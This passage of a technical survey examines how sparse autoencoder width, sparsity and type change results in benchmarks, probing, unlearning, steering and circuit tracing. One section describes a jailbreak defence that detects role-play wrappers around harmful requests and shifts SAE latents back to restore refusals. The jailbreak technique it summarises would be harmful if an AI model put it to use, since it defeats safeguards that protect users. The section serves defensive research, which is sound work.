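Karvonen and colleagues trained every width on the same amount of data, so the widest SAEs may have needed more training. They also tested Gemma Scope SAEs with up to 1 million latents and found that absorption, SCR and TPP again got worse with width. Google trained its wider SAEs on more tokens, so undertraining is unlikely to explain the absorption result. Unlearning scores for the same SAEs depended heavily on the layer and were near zero at the last layer tested in each model, whatever the width.

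### Whether better reconstruction means better task scores

Karvonen and colleagues rank the seven SAE types by loss recovered at L0s below 100. From best to worst, they are BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and ReLU. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth but did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, especially at L0s of 40 to 200. P-annealing SAEs beat Gated SAEs on absorption despite reconstructing less well.

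ReLU SAEs came last on loss recovered and also did worst on absorption, SCR, RAVEL and TPP. A developer choosing by reconstruction would therefore have avoided a poor type, but would have missed the best one for most of these tasks. At L0s between 100 and 500, most types reconstructed about equally well, so reconstruction was even less useful for choosing between them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found a similar mismatch in *SynthSAEBench*, which uses artificial data with known features. Matching-pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time to explain the part of the activation that earlier latents missed, had the best reconstruction but did poorly on probing and on matching the true features. Matryoshka SAEs did best on both despite poor reconstruction.

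However, some of the tests are unreliable. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin ran each test five times on the canonical Gemma Scope SAE with 65k latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the test's random seed changed between runs, so any difference in scores was noise. The table shows how far apart two SAEs must score, with one run each, for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

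| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, overall score | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

Chanin recommends against using SCR or TPP, which had worse problems than noise. Chanin scored SAEs repeatedly during training and found that when the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, as though an untrained SAE were better than a trained one. On artificial data, a perfect dictionary scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained SAEs did. When the test removed 10 latents, TPP scores had almost no correlation with how well the dictionaries matched the true features.

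This weakens some of the *SAEBench* results. The decline in SCR and TPP scores for wide Gemma Scope SAEs could partly reflect their longer training. But Matryoshka SAEs still lead on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing, and RAVEL scores are still better at an L0 above 400.

### Probing with every Gemma Scope dictionary at one layer

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers built on SAE latents beat classifiers built on the original activations. They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a front page. For each dataset, they chose the $k$ latents whose average activation on the last token differed most between the yes and no examples, and trained a logistic regression on them.

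Each classifier's score was its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gives 1.

Kantamneni and colleagues first tried every Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary classifiers did best. Higher L0 gave better results. Width hardly mattered, though wider dictionaries did very slightly worse on average. They therefore kept the SAE with the highest L0 at each of three widths (16k, 131k and 1M), and used $k$ = 16 and $k$ = 128.

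This could still fit the *SAEBench* finding that a moderate L0 is best for probing, because the highest L0s that Kantamneni and colleagues plot may be moderate in *SAEBench*'s range. *SAEBench* tested L0s up to about 1,000, while one of the denser Gemma Scope SAEs in their plot has an L0 of 193. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also saw probing scores peak at an L0 of about 200 in Gemma 2 2B.

In their main comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues chose the method with the highest validation AUC for each dataset, then measured its AUC on separate test data. They did this first with five ordinary methods, then with SAE classifiers added. An SAE classifier was chosen for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test AUC fell slightly. SAEs also didn't help on average when training examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. In a separate comparison where some training labels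 were wrong, one SAE classifier did worse than logistic regression.

This result probably doesn't depend on a poor choice of dictionary. Kantamneni and colleagues used the L0s that had worked best for probing. They acknowledge choosing these L0s partly by test scores, which could only help the SAEs. They got similar results on Llama 3.1 8B with a 128k-latent Llama Scope dictionary with an L0 of 55. That release has no denser dictionary at the same layer, so the Llama result is weaker evidence.

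The choice of SAE could matter more in their test of changed conditions, such as translating the examples into another language. For that test they used a single SAE with 131k latents and an L0 of 114, because Neuronpedia had descriptions of its latents. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English with an AUC above 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Another SAE might have a latent that covers both languages.

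Another finding, that the well-known CoLA dataset contains mislabelled sentences, looks much less dependent on the dictionary. A latent in the 1M dictionary fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many that CoLA labels as grammatical. Kantamneni and colleagues asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. Ordinary logistic regression also pointed to mislabelled sentences. The researchers found the problem through the SAE, but the evidence for it doesn't require that particular latent.

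Changing the dictionary also makes little difference in some other tasks. *Less is Enough* (2026) uses SAE latents to generate varied training data, and reports stable results across several dictionary sizes and values of $k$ on Llama 3.1 8B. Raising $k$ improved reconstruction but changed task performance only slightly. Layer choice mattered somewhat more, as toxic text detection differed by 3.46% between layers 16 and 24.

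Width can matter when a task uses many latents at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) tests SAEs on matching items from a set of formal mathematics problems, giving rare latents more weight. A score of 1 would mean the right match always came first. With the canonical Gemma Scope dictionary at each width, the score rose from 0.82 at 16k latents to 0.89 at 65k and 0.93 at 1M. Someone who loaded only the default 16k dictionary would underestimate the method. But the canonical dictionaries don't have exactly the same L0, and the wider ones were trained for longer, so width may not explain the whole gain.

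### Dictionary size and unlearning

*Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* tests whether a wider dictionary makes it easier to suppress knowledge of one subject without harming the rest. Hatua, Cano and Subudhi taught four language models facts about invented authors. They then trained SAEs of five widths, from 4K to 64K, at every layer.

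To make a model forget an author, they ranked latents by how much more strongly each one fired on that author than on the authors to be kept. They turned down the top 50, 100, 200 or 500, with the strongest suppression for the latents at the top of the list. They measured the result by selectivity:

$$S = \frac{\Delta_{\text{forget}} + 10^{-5}}{\Delta_{\text{retain}} + 10^{-5}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{forget}}$ is the increase in prediction loss on the author to be forgotten, and $\Delta_{\text{retain}}$ is the increase on the others. A value above 1 means the loss increases more on the author to be forgotten. The table gives the average across layers.

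| Width | GPT-2 Small | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.34 | 2.55 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 8K | 2.27 | 2.60 | 1.10 | 3.57 |
| 16K | 2.17 | 2.62 | 4.32 | 4.35 |
| 32K | 2.06 | 2.92 | 5.18 | 4.63 |
| 64K | 2.03 | 3.48 | 5.52 | 6.06 |

Wider dictionaries helped the two larger models a lot and slightly hurt the smallest. Hatua and colleagues suggest that a wide dictionary helps when it has separate latents for the material to forget and the material to keep. To check, they measured the overlap between the latents active on each. Among the 2,048 latents most specific to the target author, overlap fell from 0.90 to 0.47 in GPT-2 Large as width increased, which fits the explanation. But overlap fell gradually, while most of the gain in selectivity came between 8K and 16K. In Llama, this overlap rose between 4K and 16K even though selectivity improved.

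Selectivity is a ratio, so it can hide large differences in how much the model forgets. The next table shows the rise in perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, at the narrowest and widest settings.

| Model | 4K: forget | 4K: retain | 64K: forget | 64K: retain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 94.3 | 42.1 | 18.3 | 10.3 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 17.5 | 7.0 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
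| GPT-2 Large | 20.6 | 12.7 | 108.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.2 | 3.0 | 132.7 | 23.8 |

In Llama, the 64K dictionary damaged the knowledge meant to be kept more than the 4K dictionary damaged the knowledge meant to be removed. In GPT-2 Medium, the 64K dictionary removed much less of the target knowledge than the 4K dictionary did, and the ratio between the changes in target and retained knowledge was about the same at both widths. A fairer comparison would adjust the suppression strength at each width until the harm to retained knowledge was equal.

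It is also hard to know how much of the effect comes from width, because the sparsity penalty weakened as width increased. Hatua and colleagues describe the sparsity settings as the same at every width, but their appendix defines the penalty as λ times the average value of the latents, which falls when latents that stay at zero are added. With λ fixed, as it was for Llama, the penalty on the same total activation is 16 times smaller at 64K than at 4K. For the GPT-2 models, λ also fell by a factor of 16, so the penalty fell by a factor of 256.

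The wider dictionaries were therefore probably less sparse, but the paper doesn't report L0. Lower sparsity can't be the whole explanation, because the three GPT-2 models used the same penalties and responded differently to width. TopK SAEs with the same $k$ at every width would isolate the effect of width better.

### Using text to correct causal estimates

The best sparsity can differ even between two measures of success on the same task. *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (Zhong, Keith and Field, 2026) uses SAEs to estimate causal effects. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether reading an article on a phone makes people more likely to share it. The article's topic could affect both which device people use and whether they share the article, so the researcher has to compare readers of similar articles.

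Zhong and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on embeddings of whole documents and used the latents to decide which documents were similar. They took real documents, simulated the treatment and the outcome from topic labels, and set the true effect to 2 so they could check whether their method recovered it. In their main experiments, the SAE had 128 latents with $k$ = 32.

The method starts with a small set of latents that predict treatment and adds more until the remaining latents provide no significant extra information. It then compares treated and untreated documents with similar values on the selected latents.

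Zhong and colleagues tried $k$ = 8, 16, 32 and 64 on 62,007 European Union legal texts. Sparser SAEs generally gave estimates closer to the true effect and let the researchers keep more of the data. Denser SAEs had better coverage, meaning a larger share of the confidence intervals contained the true effect. Zhong and colleagues advise choosing $k$ according to which measure matters more.

A likely reason for the conflict is that documents are harder to match when more latents are active. At $k$ = 32, even after selecting latents, the method could match only 0.42% of treated documents, yet 91% of its intervals contained the true effect. Estimates from so few documents have wide intervals, which are more likely to contain the true effect. Better coverage at a higher $k$ may therefore partly reflect wider intervals rather than a better description of the documents.

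If the selection step needs nearly every latent to predict treatment, the dictionary is probably too small to represent everything relevant. With 128 latents, the method selected a median of more than 40 in the more complex settings. With 32 latents, it selected nearly all of them. Zhong and colleagues also reduced $k$ from 32 to 8 to keep the same proportion of latents active, so the lower L0 could have contributed to this result.

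The check can expose a dictionary that is too small, but passing it doesn't prove that a dictionary is large enough, because a topic could be missing from every latent without the method detecting it. The selected latents are also a poor basis for conclusions about the documents. In one setting, the number selected ranged from 22 to 109 across simulations using the same SAE.

### The best of many dictionaries

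If the best dictionary depends on the task, it makes sense to try several, but much of the top-scoring dictionary's lead can then be due to luck.

Suppose a researcher tests dictionaries on 400 labelled examples, and each dictionary has a true accuracy of 80%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The table shows the average highest score, assuming the scores vary independently.

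| Dictionaries tried | Winner's score on the examples used to choose it | Winner's score on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80% |
| 5 | 82.3% | 80% |
| 20 | 83.7% | 80% |
| 100 | 85.0% | 80% |

A researcher who tried 20 dictionaries and picked the highest-scoring one would appear to gain almost four points, even though the choice made no difference. The apparent gain is usually smaller in practice because dictionaries from one sweep tend to fail on the same examples.

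Choosing the highest-scoring dictionary can still be worthwhile when the dictionaries differ in long-run accuracy. If their long-run accuracies also had a standard deviation of 2 points around 80%, the highest scorer of 20 would, on average, score 85.3% and have a long-run accuracy of 82.6%, so about half of the apparent gain would be real.

To keep selection from inflating the reported score, researchers can train the classifiers on one part of the data, choose the dictionary on a second, and report its score on a held-out third. Kantamneni and colleagues did this in their main comparison. Adding SAE classifiers there gave the procedure more opportunities to pick one that had scored well by chance, which probably contributed to the slight drop in test performance.

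They were less strict when they compared eight SAE architectures. For each architecture, they averaged test scores across datasets and kept the L0 with the highest average. Newer architectures scored slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant. Picking the L0 by test score inflates all the scores somewhat, and would favour any architecture with more L0s to choose from.

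The unlearning score in *SAEBench* is also the best of several attempts. Karvonen and colleagues tried 16 combinations of settings for each SAE, discarded those that harmed other knowledge too much, and reported the lowest accuracy on dangerous biology among the rest. The score therefore probably overstates how much dangerous knowledge a user would remove with the same settings, as measured on new questions. Comparisons between SAEs are safer because each gets 16 attempts, but an SAE with more attempts that pass the filter has more chances to score well by luck.

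A held-out set can't correct for a lucky training run. In the audit of *SAEBench*, Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three seeds each. On nine of the 34 measures, including probing with a single latent on the smaller set of tasks, each seed had a different winning variant. If the variants were equally good, the three winners would all differ 37.5% of the time. New test examples could confirm that one of these trained dictionaries works well, but a researcher who wants to recommend its settings would have to retrain with new seeds.

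## Steering results across sweeps

Steering changes a model's output by altering its activations while it runs. The simplest way to steer with an SAE is to pick one latent and add its direction to the activation $x$ at one layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m\, d$$

Here $d$ is the latent's direction, $m$ is a typical size for that latent, such as its largest value on ordinary text, and $\alpha$ is a strength the user chooses. If the latent represents cake, the model should start writing about cake.

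If it doesn't, the dictionary may lack a clean latent for cake. The user may have picked the wrong latent, perhaps one that fires on the word "cake" but has little effect on what the model writes next. Or the steering strength may be wrong, since a weak push does nothing and a very strong one produces gibberish.

Steering strength also complicates comparisons between dictionaries, because $m$ depends on how each SAE was trained. In the worked example from the first section, an L1 penalty of 2 lowered the value of "blue square" from 5 to 4. At the same $\alpha$, steering with that SAE would be a fifth weaker, even though the direction is identical. A fair comparison therefore has to tune the strength separately for each dictionary, and preferably for each latent.

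### Ninety dictionaries of the same width

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They used five SAE types (ReLU, Gated, TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU) and six L0 levels (about 50, 80, 160, 320, 520 and 820). Every SAE had 16,384 latents, so the study varied sparsity and type but not width.

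They gave each dictionary two scores, based on 100 randomly chosen latents. They measured interpretability with the automated test from *SAEBench*, in which a language model describes each latent and then predicts whether it fires on each of 14 other passages.

The steering score comes from AxBench, a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues published in 2025. Wang and colleagues steered with each latent on ten instructions at six strengths, chose the best strength on five of the instructions, and measured the result on the other five. GPT-4o-mini rated each output 0, 1 or 2 on three things: whether it contained the concept in the latent's description ($C$), whether it was relevant to the instruction ($I$), and whether it was fluent ($F$). The score is the harmonic mean:

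$$\text{steering score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

If any rating is 0, the whole score is 0. For example, a fluent paragraph about cake scores 0 if the instruction was about tax law and the model ignored it.

Steering with a randomly chosen latent usually failed, with average scores of 0.133 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.142 for Gemma 2 9B and 0.171 for Qwen, out of a maximum of 2. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, when all three ratings are 1, so at least 82% of the outputs on Qwen and at least 85% on each Gemma model must have scored zero.

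Wang and colleagues then asked whether more interpretable dictionaries steer better. They measured Kendall's rank correlation between interpretability and steering scores, which is 1 if the two scores put every pair of dictionaries in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. Over all 90 dictionaries the correlation was 0.298, so the more interpretable dictionary also had the better steering score in about 65% of pairs. The table shows how the correlation varied with L0.

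| L0 | Rank correlation | Pairs in the same order | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 | 77% | 0.003 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 68% | 0.07 |
| 160 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.38 |
| 320 | 0.18 | 59% | 0.37 |
| 520 | −0.22 | 39% | 0.28 |
| 820 | −0.05 | 48% | 0.85 |

Only the correlation at an L0 of 50 is clearly different from zero. Each row has just 15 dictionaries, five from each model, so some of the correlation could come from differences between the models. For someone choosing among SAE types, the interpretability score seems to be a reasonable guide to steering at an L0 of 50 and a poor one at 160 or more. Wang and colleagues don't report the average steering score at each L0, so the study doesn't show which L0 steers best.

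Even the modest overall correlation may exaggerate the connection, because both scores depend on the same written descriptions. If a description is wrong, the language model will make bad predictions from it, and GPT-4o-mini will check the steered text for the wrong concept. A dictionary whose latents have strong and consistent effects could therefore score badly on both measures because its descriptions are wrong.

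#### Choosing latents by their effect on the output

Wang and colleagues suspected that many latents are bad for steering, so they looked for a way to identify the good ones. They gave the model a neutral opening ("From my experience,"), amplified one latent, and measured how much the log-probability of the most likely next token changed. They preferred latents that caused a large change in either direction. The table compares this method with using all 100 latents and with the output score, an earlier rule from Arad and colleagues that also selects latents by their effect on the model's output.

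| Latents used | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Selecting latents by the change in confidence at least doubled the average score on each model with the same dictionaries. Some of this gain is probably luck, because Wang and colleagues tried several subsets of latents for each SAE, some very small, and kept the one that steered best. They report an average improvement of 52.5% over the output score, but the averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%. The 52.5% figure may be an average over individual dictionaries, which a few large percentage gains can raise substantially.

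They also conclude that interpretability stops mattering once a user selects effective latents, based on a correlation of −0.07 between a dictionary's interpretability and its percentage gain from selection. But a low starting score inflates the percentage gain. A dictionary that improves from 0.05 to 0.15 gains 200%, while one that improves from 0.3 to 0.6 gains 100% but ends with a score four times as high. The more interpretable dictionaries might therefore still steer better after selection.

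### Thirteen dictionaries in a jailbreak defence

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse, for example by wrapping the request in a role-play. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, use SAEs to undo the wrapper's effect. They run the same harmful request with and without the wrapper, and record each latent's average value on the words of the request alone. They keep the latents that change consistently across many pairs, rank them, and shift the top ones back by their average change while the model runs. They also add back the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, so that reconstruction error doesn't harm the model.

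They measured safety with two automated graders of harmful answers, and usefulness by averaging scores for knowledge, instruction-following and fluency. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the defence raised safety from 53.3 to 70.4 out of 100 when each of the three usefulness scores could fall by at most 10 points. A similar method that shifts the raw activations, without an SAE, reached 57.3 under the same limit. On Gemma 2 9B, the two methods were almost equal, at 70.5 and 70.1.

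Those results use one dictionary per model, with 65k latents and an L0 of 73 for Gemma 2 2B, and 131k latents and an L0 of 153 for Gemma 2 9B. To find out how much the choice matters, Assogba and colleagues also tried 13 Gemma Scope SAEs with different sparsity levels, and measured L0 and FVU on their own data. Neither measure was consistently related to the balance of safety and usefulness.

The comparison of 13 dictionaries includes a plot of the results for each one but no numbers for the spread, so it is evidence against a simple trend but not evidence that all 13 work equally well. The dictionaries are also split across three combinations of model and SAE family, with only about four in each, so a steady trend would have to be fairly strong to be noticeable.

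Their result is also compatible with there being a correct L0, because if steering were best at a middle L0 and got worse on both sides, there would be no consistent upward or downward trend. Assogba and colleagues suggest that steering depends on whether a dictionary has useful directions for jailbreaks at the chosen layer, and that L0 and FVU are too coarse to show this. If they are right, a user has to try several dictionaries on the actual task.

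### Steering with many latents at once

The jailbreak defence often needed tens or hundreds of latents to work well. There is a good reason to expect a method like this to depend less on the dictionary than steering with a single latent does. Because an SAE's output is a sum, a fixed change to any number of latents is equivalent to adding one vector to the activation:

$$v = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \Delta_i\, d_i$$

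Here $S$ is the set of selected latents and $\Delta_i$ is the shift applied to latent $i$. Two dictionaries can produce the same $v$ from different latents.

For example, suppose a user wants to push an activation in the direction (1, 1, 0). With the directions "blue", "square" and "large", the user raises the first two by 1 each. The second dictionary in the section on random seeds covers the same space with "blue square" (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), (−2/3, 1/3, 2/3) and (1/3, −2/3, 2/3). Raising "blue square" by 4/3 and lowering each of the others by 1/3 gives the same push. If the user can choose only one latent, the best option in the first dictionary has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the intended push, and the best in the second has 0.94.

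This works only if both dictionaries cover the relevant directions and the method selects enough of the right latents. A method that keeps the top 20 latents from each dictionary could still produce two different steering vectors.

#### A case where the latents nearly cancel out

The clearest example of stability comes from image classification. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues (2025) steer CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written labels. They encode the image with a TopK SAE and amplify all the active latents by the same factor, so the user doesn't have to choose one. They then add the resulting change to CLIP's original activation.

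They tried 13 dictionaries, with widths from 4 to 16 times that of the activation and $k$ from 64 to 512. Accuracy ranged only from 64.10% to 64.61%. In their main results, steering raised accuracy on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 categories, from 61.07% to 64.52%, so the sweep probably used the same data. On 10,000 test images, the sampling error of a single accuracy score is about half a point, roughly the size of the whole spread.

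However, a formula in the same paper shows that the individual latents hardly matter to this method. With $b$ for the average activation that the SAE has learned and $\hat{x}$ for its reconstruction, the steered activation, before the method rescales it to its original length, is

$$x' = x + \alpha\,(x - b) + \alpha\,(\hat{x} - x)$$

The first addition exaggerates whatever makes this image different from the average image. The second is the SAE's reconstruction error. If two dictionaries reconstruct well and have learned the same average, they produce nearly the same shift, even if they have no latents in common. The stable accuracy is therefore reassuring for anyone who uses this method, but it is almost no evidence about whether a particular latent would work as well in another dictionary.

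The steering vectors differed more than this suggests. Chatzoudis and colleagues found average cosine similarities between 0.14 and 0.96 across the 13 settings. If two SAEs shared the same learned average and each left 30% of the variance unexplained, the similarity should be at least about 0.4, so the learned averages or the errors must vary quite a lot between some settings. Since accuracy barely changed, a range of steering vectors seems to work for this task.

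Training data mattered much more than width or $k$. On photographs of aircraft, an SAE trained on similar photographs raised accuracy from 24.87% to 27.69%, while one trained on three other image datasets lowered it to 18.57%. The second SAE reconstructed unfamiliar images poorly, which made the error term in the formula large.

#### Evidence from language models

*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) presents a method that builds each steering vector from many latents, so that their firing pattern moves towards the pattern for a target set of texts. The task was to make a model ask a particular kind of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. The method worked on Llama 3.1 8B with a TopK SAE trained for the study, and on Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope SAEs at two layers. In most comparisons, it did better than an earlier method that also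 combines SAE latents.

This shows that the approach works on more than one dictionary, but because the model changed along with the SAE, it doesn't show how sensitive the results are to width or sparsity. Combining latents plausibly makes steering more robust, but these studies support this only indirectly. A proper test would steer with one latent and with many on every dictionary in the same sweep, then compare how much each method's results vary.

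A robust defence also wouldn't make the list of selected latents reliable. On Llama 3.1 8B, Assogba and colleagues found that their top latent often fires on text about free speech and freedom of assembly, which seems relevant, but another of the top four is described as relating to health-conscious drinks. They caution that it is hard to explain the behaviour using individual latents.

### Predicting how hard a latent is to steer

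A general finding about how latents behave can hold at several widths even if individual latents don't recur across them. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested whether the arrangement of directions in a dictionary predicts how strongly each latent must be steered to have an effect. They selected latents that fired more on harmful requests than on ordinary text and that had some effect on the output. They then added each latent's direction at increasing strengths and recorded the lowest strength that raised the share of refusals by 10 percentage points.

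For each latent they also calculated neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between the latent's direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. This requires only the decoder, so a user can calculate it before running the model. For latents that reached the 10-point target, the table shows the rank correlation between neighbour density and the strength needed.

| Model and layer | Width | Latents that reached the target | Average strength needed | Correlation with density |
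|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16k | 88 of 100 | 3.39 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65k | 89 of 100 | 3.39 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16k | 73 of 100 | 3.84 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16k | 73 of 75 | 4.25 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16k | 54 of 100 | 4.83 | −0.327 |

Latents in crowded regions needed less steering strength at both widths. The correlation looks stronger at 65k, but with fewer than 90 latents in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance. The average strength needed was the same at both widths to two decimal places. Changing the layer had a larger effect than changing the width.

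Khan and colleagues explain the pattern by noting that pushing the activation along one direction also moves it along similar directions. If the neighbouring latents also promote refusal, the push has a stronger effect. In the 9B model at layer 20, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with the average direction of the selected refusal latents as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents were.

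The relation is too weak to set the strength for a particular latent, and a density cut-off from one dictionary wouldn't carry over to another. Average density was 0.19 at 16k and 0.32 at 65k, so a density of 0.25 would be above average in the narrower dictionary and below average in the wider one. The study covers only refusal, and on Qwen3 8B the correlation among latents that reached the target was close to zero.

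A latent that needs little strength to steer may still be imprecise. The mixing that a low L0 can cause would also raise neighbour density. By this measure the affected latents might look easier to steer, even though steering one would change several things at once. Khan and colleagues left side effects for future work, so we can't tell helpful neighbours from this kind of mixing in their results.

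### AxBench and the case for a higher L0

In AxBench, the best-known negative result on steering with SAEs, Wu and colleagues concluded that even simple baselines outperform SAEs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 is part of the reason, because steering with a latent that mixes correlated features would move the model in directions that never occur in its normal activations. They don't support this explanation with a steering experiment.

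Wang and colleagues used AxBench's scoring on their 90 dictionaries, which have L0s both below and above the suggested level, so the results allow a rough test. They say their Gemma 2 2B dictionaries come from layer 12, although the numbering of some example latents suggests layer 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso put the correct L0 for layer 12 at about 200 to 250. Ten of the 30 dictionaries for this model have L0s of 160 or 320, on either side of that range. The average score over all 30 is 0.133 out of 2, so these ten can't average more than 0.40, even if the other 20 all scored zero. An L0 near the supposedly correct value therefore wasn't enough to make randomly chosen latents steer well.

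Sparser dictionaries probably had somewhat better steering scores in this study. Interpretability scores were generally higher at low L0, and within four of the five SAE types, where the dictionaries differed only in L0 and model, more interpretable dictionaries tended to steer better, with correlations of 0.32 to 0.42. But differences between the models could explain part of this, and denser dictionaries may have scored lower because of worse descriptions rather than worse directions.

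A low L0 is therefore unlikely to be the main reason steering is weak under AxBench's scoring. It could still contribute, particularly for a user who finds latents without relying on descriptions. The choice of latents is a better-supported explanation, since selecting them by their effect at least doubled the average scores, even if some of that gain was luck.

Later replies to AxBench also focus on how users choose latents. Assogba and colleagues argue that earlier attempts used only a handful of latents and may have trusted automatic descriptions too much. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), whose full title includes the claim that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", treats an SAE as a set of unlabeled linear classifiers. On this view, a user first has to find the latent that matches the desired concept, and a written description is only one way to do so.

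Jedryszek and Crook found that penalising large weights during training improved steering, which they attribute mainly to the removal of weak or redundant latents. They tested steering only at $k$ = 40, so the benefit may not extend to other sparsity levels. Isolating the effect of L0 would require steering towards the same concepts with every dictionary in a sweep, choosing latents by the same rule, and tuning the steering strength separately for each dictionary. Wang and colleagues didn't do this, because they used a separate list of 100 concepts for each dictionary.

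## Circuit claims across dictionaries

A circuit claim is a claim that certain latents, connected in a certain way, produce a certain output. For example, a latent for plural nouns might activate a later latent that promotes plural verbs, which makes the model write "are" instead of "is". Because a circuit claim depends on several latents and the links between them, changing the dictionary can undermine it in more ways than it can undermine a claim about a single latent.

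### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia 70M. They write each activation as $x = \hat{x} + \varepsilon(x)$, the SAE's reconstruction plus an error term. The equation is exact, so they can treat every latent and error term as a node in the model's own computation.

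To find the nodes that matter, they use pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and a score $m$, the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node's indirect effect is the change in $m$ when the node takes the value it has on the other prompt. Running the model again for every node would be slow, so the simplest version estimates the effect from a gradient:

$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

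Marks and colleagues take gradients at ten points between the two values to improve accuracy. They keep nodes whose effect exceeds a threshold, then select edges in a similar way.

They test a circuit $C$ by setting everything outside it to its average value and measuring how much of the full model's score remains:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

$M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. On subject–verb agreement, feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, while neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The hand-annotated graph for sentences like "The athlete that the managers like" had 86 nodes and a faithfulness of only 0.21.

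### Attribution graphs

The nodes in an attribution graph usually come from transcoders. In the Anthropic paper *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues use cross-layer transcoders. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and adds to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. They trained versions with 300,000 to 10 million latents on an 18-layer research model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

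For a single prompt, they replace the MLPs with the transcoder, hold the attention patterns and normalisation at their original values, and add back the transcoder's errors. This version gives exactly the same output as the original model, and its latents affect one another in a simple way. The edge from latent $s$ to latent $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how strongly $s$ is active and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between them on that prompt. The sum of a latent's incoming edges is its score before the activation function. Pruning then removes about nine in ten nodes, and researchers group similar latents by hand into "supernodes".

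One graph traces how the research model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Latents for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" activate latents that promote each word's first letter, and these activate a latent for saying "DAG".

### What the dictionary decides

A graph can contain only latents that are in the dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all twelve. The latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. A claim about a supernode, which is a group of latents, will probably hold up better across dictionaries than a claim about one of its latents, because several specific latents can replace one general latent. But two researchers might group the same latents differently.

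The dictionary also determines how much of the computation falls into error nodes, which have no inputs and so can't be traced back any further. When Ameisen and colleagues studied Haiku's refusal of a malware request with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and they couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream errors severely disrupted the model, so their circuits depend on error terms that nobody can interpret. They also noticed that qualitatively better SAEs left a smaller share of the total effect on error nodes.

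Ameisen and colleagues chose a sparsity target, L0s in the low hundreds, because early tests at that level gave interpretable results in their graph viewer. This is a sensible way to get readable graphs, but it means the graphs are readable partly because the sparsity was chosen to make them so.

### Comparing transcoders by size and type

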